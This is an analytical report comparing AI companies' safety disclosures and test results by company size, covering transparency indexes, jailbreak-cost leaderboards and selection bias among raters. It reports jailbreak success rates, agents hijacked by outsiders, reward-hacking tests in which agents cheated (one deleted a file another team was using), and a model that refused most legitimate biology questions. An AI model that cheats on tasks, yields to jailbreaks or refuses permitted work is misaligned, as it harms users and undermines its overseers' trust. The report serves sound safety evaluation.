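The five conglomerates average 46.4, the two large independents 40.5 and the five smaller developers 40.4. Adding xAI to the smaller developers lowers their average to 36.0. The conglomerates lead only because of IBM, without which they average 34.3. Disclosure scores therefore do not follow the order by size seen in the safety grades.

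Wan and colleagues report a larger gap in their own comparison, with established companies averaging 46.4 and startups 35.6. However, these averages don't match their stated groups, which include xAI among the established companies. Using those groups and the final scores, established companies average 41.0 and startups 40.4.

The startups' scores vary widely around their average. Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all score between 31 and 46. Writer and AI21 Labs score far above that range, while Mistral and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, score far below it. A startup can evidently disclose much more than the largest companies do, but small companies aren't always open.

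### Submitted and compiled reports

The companies that submitted reports average 54.1, more than twice the 25.0 average of those that did not. This gap could distort the comparison by size, because only two of the five smaller developers submitted one, compared with four of the five conglomerates. The next table makes the comparison within each class.

| Class | Average with a submitted report | Average without one |
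|---|---|---|
| Large independent | 35 (OpenAI) | 46 (Anthropic) |
| Conglomerate | 51.5 (IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta) | 26 (Alibaba Cloud) |
| Smaller | 69 (Writer, AI21 Labs) | 21.3 (DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney) |
| xAI | – | 14 |

Among companies that submitted reports, the smaller developers did best and OpenAI did worst. Among those that did not, the larger companies did better, with Anthropic first and the smaller developers behind Alibaba Cloud. These groups are tiny, but whether a company submitted a report predicts its score better than its size does, at least outside the large independents.

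Part of the gap comes from the method. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports got any points. Some of this information, such as an organization chart of the team behind the model, is unlikely to be public unless someone asks for it.

The rest probably reflects the companies' attitudes to openness. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a report should barely affect, such as whether the company has released the model's weights or published a change log. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's survey, which most of its smaller developers did not answer.

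Mistral scored 55 in 2024, when it submitted a report, and 18 in 2025, when it did not. This drop doesn't show how much submission matters, because Mistral's flagship also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one and the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators. Anthropic also stopped submitting reports and lost only five points, though it did discuss its draft scores with the researchers at length. Meta lost 29 points even though it kept submitting reports.

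### Disclosure about safety

A company can score well by publishing its energy use and the sources of its training data, which say little about whether its model is dangerous. Four groups of indicators, 22 in all, are much closer to safety:

- **Risks (5):** which dangers the company considered, its test results, and who outside the company tested the model.
- **Mitigations (5):** what it did in training to reduce those risks, whether that worked, and how it protects the weights from theft.
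- **Monitoring (7):** what happens after release, including bug bounties, incident reports and work with governments.
- **Downstream safeguards (5):** protections in the company's products and for other businesses that build on the model.

The table converts the published percentages for each group back into points.

| Developer | Risks | Mitigations | Monitoring | Downstream safeguards | Total out of 22 |
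|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Writer | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
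| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The large independents average 16.5 points, the conglomerates 11.0 and the smaller developers 8.6, the same order as in the Future of Life Institute's grades. On the other 78 indicators, the smaller developers average 31.8 points and the large independents 24. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they build their models but are relatively open about the risks.

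The gap between smaller developers and conglomerates is weaker evidence, because it disappears when IBM is excluded. AI21 Labs and Writer both disclose more about safety than Google, Amazon or Meta. Mistral scores slightly higher than Meta, mostly because of its information for customers and its arrangements after release. Mistral's only point for risks and mitigations is for describing how it protects its model weights.

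The choice of indicators affects these totals slightly. They omit a few safety topics, such as whistleblower protection and the level of risk at which a company would delay a release, which belong to groups that Wan and colleagues do not score separately for safety. Restricting the comparison to risks and mitigations gives the same order, with averages of 7.0, 3.6 and 2.6 out of ten.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did so for risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI showed how much their mitigations helped, and no company released what outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Disclosures about risks and mitigations are among the most useful for judging safety, and the only one from a startup was AI21 Labs' risk results.

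Not submitting a report is a poor excuse for a low score on risks and mitigations, because companies can publish this information in an ordinary model card. Anthropic earned 16 of the 22 safety points without submitting a report, while the other five companies that didn't submit one averaged 3.2.

### What business customers want

The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues sorted companies by whether they offer a phone app for consumers, direct access for software developers, or both. The four companies that serve only businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68. The seven that serve both groups average 30.3, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5.

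A business that builds a product on someone else's model, such as a bank, takes on some of the model's risks. It may therefore want to know where the training data came from, how the model did in safety tests and what protections it can add. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't need most of this information. IBM advertises its Granite models partly on trust, and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data.

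All four business-focused companies submitted reports, which could explain their lead, but they also score well above the other three companies that submitted reports, which average 35.7. Amazon doesn't fit well with business focus as the explanation, since its score of 39 is lower than Google's. Neither does a company that declined to take part, saying that this type of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

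Companies can also give customers information that they do not make public. Writer said it would describe its risk evaluations in a technical report available to customers under a nondisclosure agreement, and it received no point for publishing the results. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* finds that AI companies increasingly share information privately and that voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage this. If business customers are satisfied with private reports, their demand for information will do little to help outside researchers get it.

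The risks that matter to customers may not be the most severe ones. Writer, which sells to businesses, published thresholds for toxic answers, factual errors, bias and leaks of personal data. It said it would block a release if more than 3% of answers in a test were toxic, for example. It gave no threshold for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Cohere, which also sells to businesses, takes a similar approach in its safety framework. AI21 Labs, however, included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on its list of risks.

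The startups may also be more open because they have fewer secrets worth protecting. Google told the researchers that publishing its training compute could help competitors work out its methods. Writer published its figure, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the final training run, which is roughly an eighth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The whole model cost $7 million to $8 million. Writer and AI21 Labs are therefore better evidence of what a small company can disclose than of how a small company near the frontier behaves. DeepSeek and Mistral are better examples of such a company, and both score below average.

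### Points for doing nothing

A company can score high on the safety indicators without being careful. According to the scoring notes in AI21 Labs' report, a company can earn seven of the ten points for risks and mitigations, as many as Anthropic and OpenAI each earned, by stating that it hasn't done the safety work being scored. For example, it can say that nobody outside the company tested the model, that it took no steps in training to reduce risks, and that it does not protect the weights.

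No company went that far, but AI21 Labs got the point on theft prevention by noting that anyone can download its model, which the researchers took to mean that it had no safeguards against theft. Giving a point for this is reasonable in a measure of transparency, since users are better off knowing, but it would make no sense in a safety grade.

When asked whether its mitigations worked, Writer similarly answered that it does "not mitigate risk in this way". The researchers gave the answer a zero because Writer had said elsewhere that it does.

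The scores for outside testing before release are an even less reliable guide to safety. The published totals imply that only IBM and Writer earned this point. Writer named a single tester, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools. Writer's answer repeats the researchers' sample answer almost word for word, with the leaderboard's initials in place of METR's. The researchers say in their notes on a related indicator that it is unclear what risks the leaderboard evaluates.

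AI21 Labs paid two safety firms, Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI, to test its model, but got no point because it did not disclose who controlled the analysis and the release of the results. Anthropic and OpenAI also got no point, although British and American government agencies had tested earlier models from both companies before release.

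## Comparing how models' safeguards hold up in tests

A company can describe its safeguards at length in a model card and still release a model whose safeguards fail as soon as someone attacks it. Researchers who tested models by attacking them found the strongest safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic and very weak ones at DeepSeek and Z.ai. But models from Google, xAI and Nvidia have also done badly in some tests, so the results don't follow company size.

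### The cost of getting past safeguards

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on July 29, 2026. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards. Its software generated attacks automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts on topics such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

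FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. This threshold excludes attacks that succeed only occasionally by luck, so a model can pass the test and still give some dangerous answers.

| Model | Developer | Class | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Large independent | None found, probably over $14,000 |
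| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Large independent | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Conglomerate | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Conglomerate | $58 across all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

These figures are the cost of searching for jailbreaks with FAR.AI's software, and a skilled attacker would do better. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also left some attacks out of its tests, so the two best models may have weaknesses it did not look for. Part of the cost is presumably the fee for running prompts, which would make a cheap model look weaker than an expensive one with the same defenses. But prices would have to differ enormously to explain the more than 200-fold gap between Grok 4.5 and the two leaders.

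The two weak models came from conglomerates, while the strong ones came from companies that began as startups, so wealth doesn't guarantee good safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, but every weakness in the other models has a known remedy that another developer already uses. Google and xAI can afford to copy those remedies. It is less clear whether a startup could, and FAR.AI's comparison included no smaller developer.

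### Attacks on DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models

FAR.AI had separately tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a smaller developer's model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), published in May, it reported that low-skill attackers could get past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area it tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That is close to the worst possible result, but a success rate can't be converted into a cost, so it doesn't give DeepSeek a place on the leaderboard.

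A public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4-Pro. This looks more like neglect than a shortage of money, because testing a new model against published attacks on the old one costs little.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did only a little better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

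Anthropic, which published this research, competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks. It may also have prepared Claude for attacks of this kind. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 makes the results for Claude credible, but the figures for GLM-5.3 would be more convincing if they came from an independent tester.

Z.ai says it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also delayed releasing the weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay this way.

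Both companies' accounts could be accurate. Screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own service and don't come with the weights. If Anthropic's researchers tested a downloaded copy, the refusal training was the only safeguard in place.

Weak safeguards matter more on a capable model. Fasano and colleagues note that on September 17 the US government's testing center rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That assessment, like the center's work on Moonshot's Kimi K3, covered what the model can do, so it is evidence of danger rather than of poor safeguards.

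Fasano and colleagues found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do about five months earlier. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was also only a few months behind the leaders, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

This makes it possible to compare the two companies at a similar level of capability instead of on the same date. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3 but then let anyone download it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, but defenders got no comparable head start on attackers. This evidence suggests that the two companies' precautions differ in more than timing.

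### Refusing a plain request

Z.ai looks much better on the benchmarks behind the Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms, including first place on AIR-Bench. AIR-Bench mainly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the tests of GLM-5.3 measured whether it keeps refusing when someone tries to get around the refusal. Because a model can refuse plain requests and still give in to these attempts, Z.ai's AIR-Bench score is reassuring about casual misuse but not about determined attackers.

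The Future of Life Institute also says Alibaba Cloud performed better on the benchmarks than expected. Mistral did worst, though the benchmarks cover more than refusals. The Center for AI Safety's set, for example, also measures honesty under pressure and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

On AIR-Bench, Mistral scored less than half as high as Z.ai. Both are smaller developers that release open weights, so neither size nor open release prevents a company from training its model to refuse harmful requests. Mistral may want its model to refuse less because it sells customers control over their own AI. That would explain the lower score, but the model would still help with a larger share of harmful requests than Z.ai's.

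### Gray Swan's tracker

The newest independent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers far more models. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched it on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst as autonomous agents. The clearest numbers come from a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another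 team was still using.

| Model | Class | Release | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Large independent | Closed | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | Large independent | Closed | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Large independent | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Large independent | Closed | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models | Conglomerate | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
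| Four models, with makers including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | Conglomerate and smaller | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Conglomerate | Closed | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Conglomerate | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did badly, but the two worst results came from conglomerates' closed models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The best open-weight model also cheated slightly less often than the worst Gemini 4 model. Small differences like this mean little because the test is imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

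Models from the same company can differ more than models from different companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, the best of Google's newer models. A ranking of developers by their latest release could therefore change within months.

Releasing model weights openly probably explains less of the gap here than in tests of misuse. The tendency to cheat comes mostly from training, and a model keeps it whether it runs on the developer's servers or a customer's. The open-weight models' poor scores therefore suggest a weakness in how their developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot, trained them. The scores don't show that small size was the cause, because Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and its model was also among the worst.

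Nvidia also did badly in a competition that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of anonymized models. Of their 5.7 million attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, and 1,179 people succeeded at least once. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, at 11.4% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. In a separate test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against the same Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, according to Faisal. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test.

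Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Judging by Nvidia's results, the partnership has not made Gray Swan more lenient toward the company.

### One attempt and many

Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards are closest to FAR.AI's. They cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. Three models released in November scored as follows:

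| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even low percentages like these can matter, because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attacker would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts at a 1.4% success rate, or in 12 attempts at 5.7%.

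Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others and attackers learn from their failures. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A single success also gives an attacker much less than the reusable method FAR.AI looked for. Someone planning a weapon would probably need useful answers to many questions, so a model that blocks most of them would still hinder that person.

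A low attack success rate per attempt also offers more protection when a company hosts its own model, because the company can notice someone making 50 suspicious requests and close the account. It can't do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

### What a downloaded model lacks

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts current practices into three levels. Two practices change the model itself, two control how people use it, and one, testing before release, informs the developer's decisions about both. Only some of these practices still work once someone has downloaded the model.

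| Practice | Developer hosts the model | User downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Effective | Still effective, unless the user trains the model on that material |
| Training the model to refuse | Effective | Effective until the user trains it away |
| Monitoring requests and answers | Developer can detect and stop misuse | Absent, unless whoever runs the model adds it |
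| Controlling who has access | Developer can verify or ban users | Impossible |
| Testing before release | Developer can also fix problems later | Last chance to withhold the model |

A test that compares a hosted Claude model with a downloaded GLM model compares a model protected by both its training and outside filters with one protected by training alone. The result reflects the real risk, since an attacker would face the same difference, but it's a poor guide to how carefully each company trained its model. Removing all outside filters would make the test of training fairer. To compare the companies' services more fairly, testers would need to use the version of GLM that Z.ai hosts.

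Safeguards may also hold up better when users can't see a model's reasoning. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the security firm Superagent, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. Claude did better on fixed benchmarks, and its safeguards held up much better against an automated attacker that adapted to its answers. Superagent attributes part of the gap to what the models expose in their written reasoning. A hosted service can hide that reasoning from users, but someone running an open-weight model can read all of it.

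Releasing the weights openly is a weaker excuse for DeepSeek. The old jailbreak worked for anyone using V4-Pro through an API, which lets other software send requests to a hosted model. If that includes DeepSeek's own API, the company could have blocked a known attack there without changing the weights.

Hosting also lets a developer adjust its safeguards after release, so test results can go out of date. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts. Most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57%.

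That model had been refusing most of the legitimate questions in the test. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on tests that count only successful attacks. Some of Anthropic's advantage over open-weight developers may therefore come from refusing users' legitimate questions. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should get answers on some risky topics that other people should not, a distinction only a hosted service can make.

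### Testing a model that users can retrain

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on refusals, but they can find out how dangerous their models would be without them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 by training its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*). For biology, its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used practice challenges.

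Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. This was a good argument for releasing the weights because it didn't depend on safeguards that users could remove. The same argument would be much harder to make for a model like GLM-5.3, whose abilities are dangerous even without retraining.

A test like OpenAI's requires expert time and suitable tasks, but any company that can train a frontier model also knows how to retrain one. Such testing suits companies that release open-weight models. As of June 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute had found no published tests for dangerous capabilities from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, even on their models as released, without retraining.

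## Checking which companies the raters leave out

The evidence on smaller developers comes from very few companies, and the raters often cover different ones. The Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while SaferAI scored the frameworks of Magic and Cohere. If the companies that raters score differ systematically from those they leave out, the averages will be misleading even if the scoring is careful. This selection bias probably makes smaller developers look better than they are in SaferAI's scores and slightly worse than they are in the institute's framework grades. Correcting for it doesn't close the gap between smaller developers and the largest companies in either set of ratings.

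### How each rater chooses companies

For its index, the Future of Life Institute looks mainly for companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and are still investing in new ones. The Summer 2026 edition used Arena's rankings from April 11, 2026. Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The institute also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

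These rules leave room for judgment. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research. Mistral, which has no grade from the previous edition, is the only European company included. The institute does not say whether Mistral's ranking alone would have qualified it.

A slightly different choice of companies would have changed the smaller developers' average score. Leaving out DeepSeek alone would barely raise it, from 0.56 to about 0.6, but leaving out Mistral as well would raise it to 0.88, level with Alibaba Cloud's score, because only Z.ai would remain.

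SaferAI has the simplest rule for choosing companies. Stelling and colleagues scored every company that had kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework, and no others. This rule includes small companies regardless of how their models rank, but it also lets a company avoid a low score by not publishing a framework.

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues approached 23 developers of prominent models, aiming for a mix of countries, business types and model types. They excluded nonprofits, universities and companies that had not released a model in 2025. Only 30% of the companies agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers scored six of the others anyway: Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney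 to represent image generators.

That left ten companies without scores, and the researchers name nine of them. Z.ai and Stability AI did not reply, and Cohere, 01.AI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe and Baidu declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers don't say which company was too busy, though that sounds like a reason a small company would give.

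*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) presents FAR.AI's ranking of jailbreak costs for the latest flagship models from "four leading providers". It gives no rule for deciding which providers are leading. All the models are closed, and it notes that hosting a model lets a company add defenses that a downloaded model lacks.

This is a good reason to leave out downloaded models, but not the services that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral run themselves. FAR.AI could attack those services the same way as Claude or Gemini. Timm and colleagues already used one smaller developer's model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help write the harmful requests for their test.

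### Which developers have scores

The next table shows which developers the four raters scored, in the editions discussed so far.

| Developer | Class | FLI index | SaferAI | Transparency index | FAR.AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Large independent and conglomerate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Conglomerate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Conglomerate | Yes | No framework | Yes | No |
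| Mistral | Smaller | Yes | No framework | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | Yes | No framework | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Smaller | Yes | No framework | Did not reply | No |
| Cohere | Smaller | No | Yes | Declined | No |
| Magic | Smaller | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI21 Labs | Smaller | No | No | Yes | No |
| Writer | Smaller | No | No | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | Smaller | No | No framework | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | Smaller | No | No | No | No |
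| Reflection AI | Smaller | No | No | No | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Smaller | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Smaller | No | No | No | No |

Five of the twelve smaller developers in the table have no scores, and none has more than two. None has scores from both the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, so it is impossible to check whether these two raters would agree about a smaller developer, as they roughly do about Anthropic and OpenAI.

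Moonshot is the most surprising omission from these four raters' coverage, because the American and British governments published a joint assessment of its Kimi K3 model a week after launch, and Gray Swan tests Moonshot's models. The company may be doing more about safety than its empty row suggests. In October 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China ran an item headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

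The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes no smaller American developers. Its three smaller developers are Chinese or French, while five of its six larger ones are American. The institute could have included Magic, Writer, Reflection AI or Thinking Machines Lab, though a rule based on leaderboard rank might have excluded them.

A leaderboard can't rank a company that has no public model. Safe Superintelligence's founders said in 2024 that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan could train very powerful models for years without being ranked.

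### An invented example

Selection bias can make small companies look safer or less safe than they are. Suppose there are 30 small AI companies. Ten are careful and deserve 30 points each on a safety scale, and 20 are careless and deserve 5 each. Raters cover all the large companies, which deserve 20 points on average.

| Small companies that get a score | Their average | Large companies' apparent lead |
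|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 careful and 5 careless companies that publish a framework | 21.7 | –1.7 |
| 2 careful and 8 careless companies that reach a leaderboard | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The results conflict even though every company is scored accurately. A rater that scores only published frameworks would find small companies slightly ahead of large ones. A rater that uses a leaderboard would overstate small companies' lag by 50%.

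The first kind of bias arises because a careless company has little to put in a framework and little reason to write one. The effect of a leaderboard is harder to predict. It could favor careless companies if skipping safety tests lets them release better models sooner, or careful ones if the companies that can afford to train the best models can also afford the most safety staff.

A very small sample can mislead even without bias. If a rater picked three of the 30 companies at random, it would miss all ten careful ones 28% of the time. If it picked ten, that risk would fall below 1%. The Future of Life Institute rates three smaller developers, and SaferAI rates two.

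### Counting missing frameworks as zero

Seven smaller developers signed the Seoul commitments. SaferAI gave Magic's framework 11% and Cohere's 8%, and the other five developers (Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection, MiniMax and 01.AI) had no framework to score. One way to correct for their absence from the ratings is to give each of the five a zero. IBM and Samsung, the two conglomerates that signed but have not published a framework for severe risks, should then get zeros too. The table leaves out xAI, as did the earlier comparison of frameworks.

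| Class | Average of published frameworks | Average with missing frameworks at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Large independent | 33.5% (2 companies) | 33.5% (2 companies) |
| Conglomerate | 18.1% (7) | 14.1% (9) |
| Smaller | 9.5% (2) | 2.7% (7) |

The conglomerates' lead over the smaller developers grows from 8.6 points to 11.4. The relative gap grows much more, with the conglomerates going from about twice the smaller developers' score to about five times.

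Whether zero is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures what a company has publicly committed to in a framework, zero is correct for a company without a framework, because it has made no such commitments.

A zero is also a fair criticism of a company that promised a framework and has had time to write one. Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection made that promise in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI made it in February 2025, along with Magic and Nvidia (MLex, 2025). Magic and Nvidia have both published frameworks.

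Inflection has the best excuse of the five. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff before Inflection signed, so it may not have been building frontier models afterward. Without Inflection, the smaller developers would average 3.2%.

The zeros in the table are the lowest scores these companies could deserve, and their real practices are probably somewhat better. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with strong internal practices and thin documents can score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. This warning applies even more to a company with no document.

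This matters most for Chinese companies, which have made safety promises that SaferAI does not score. Alibaba and Baidu, for example, were among the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Signatories promise to assess risks in areas such as AI agents and to share their research findings publicly. This is a real safety pledge, but it is closer to the Seoul commitments than to a framework in which a company sets its own thresholds and says what it will do when a model reaches them.

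The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Other Chinese developers could copy this framework, but SaferAI's rule excludes it because the lab did not sign the Seoul commitments.

Chinese tests can't yet fill the gap in the evidence. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. It rated nine medium risk and four lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT has kept most of its reported results anonymous, so they are little use for comparing a conglomerate such as Alibaba with smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

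There is also no clear point at which to stop adding zeros. DeepSeek has no framework and never promised one, and other startups are surely in the same position. Counting a dozen of them would lower the smaller developers' average to 1%, but we would learn nothing more about Magic, Cohere or Mistral. The share of signatories that kept their promise (two of the seven smaller developers, against seven of the nine conglomerates) is therefore a better summary than any average with zeros in it.

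### Bias in the other two indexes

The Future of Life Institute's index seems to have the opposite problem with frameworks. It includes three smaller developers without one and omits Magic and Cohere, the two that have one. The institute probably would not have graded those two frameworks highly, though, since it gave xAI's a D and SaferAI scored xAI's above both.

If Magic and Cohere had each received a D as well, the smaller developers' average for frameworks would rise from 0.23 to 0.54, and the conglomerates' lead would fall from 1.12 to 0.81. So the choice of companies may explain about a quarter of the gap in this domain. It is much harder to guess how the missing companies would do in the other five domains, because nobody has collected the same evidence about them.

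The Transparency Index leaves out both large and small companies. A rough correction gives each missing company the average score of the companies in its class that did not write their own reports. That average is 21.3 for Cohere, Z.ai, 01.AI and Stability AI, and 26 for the five missing conglomerates. The smaller developers' average would then fall from 40.4 to about 32, and the conglomerates' from 46.4 to about 36.

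The gap between these two classes would barely change, but the smaller developers would no longer match OpenAI and Anthropic, which average 40.5. The smaller developers' good result depends heavily on Writer and AI21 Labs, two of the few companies that chose to take part. The correction may be too harsh on some of the others, because Stability AI was well above the average and Cohere was close to it in the 2023 edition, when the researchers scored companies without asking them for reports.

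### Why raters focus on the most capable models

The Future of Life Institute focuses on companies with "the most highly capable models currently available". A good argument for this is that a model has to be capable before it can do severe damage, so a careless company with a weak model is a smaller problem than a slightly careless company with the best one.

Raters also have limited time and money. Timm and colleagues calculated that running all 1,500 of their attacks on every harmful request would be too expensive even for four models, so they first screened the attacks on a small set of requests. The 2025 Transparency Index took Wan and colleagues a year. Adding 20 obscure startups to either project would make the work on OpenAI and Google less thorough.

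This is a convincing defense of using the indexes to watch the most dangerous companies. It doesn't justify using them to decide whether smaller developers lag on safety, because a company's rank affects whether it gets a score.

The defense is also weaker than it used to be, because the models just behind the leaders are now dangerous too. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. So a company outside the top ten can still release a model that would have been among the most capable in the world less than a year earlier.

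FAR.AI itself makes a strong case for wider coverage. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the weakest frontier models within reach. By that logic, raters should look hardest for capable models with poor safeguards, which may well come from companies that none of them covers.

Arena's rankings are also an imperfect guide to danger because they reflect which answers people prefer, and a model can be good at finding security holes without being pleasant to talk to. A company like Magic, which specializes in coding models, could become a serious cybersecurity risk before its models ranked highly for general conversation.

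### What a representative sample would need

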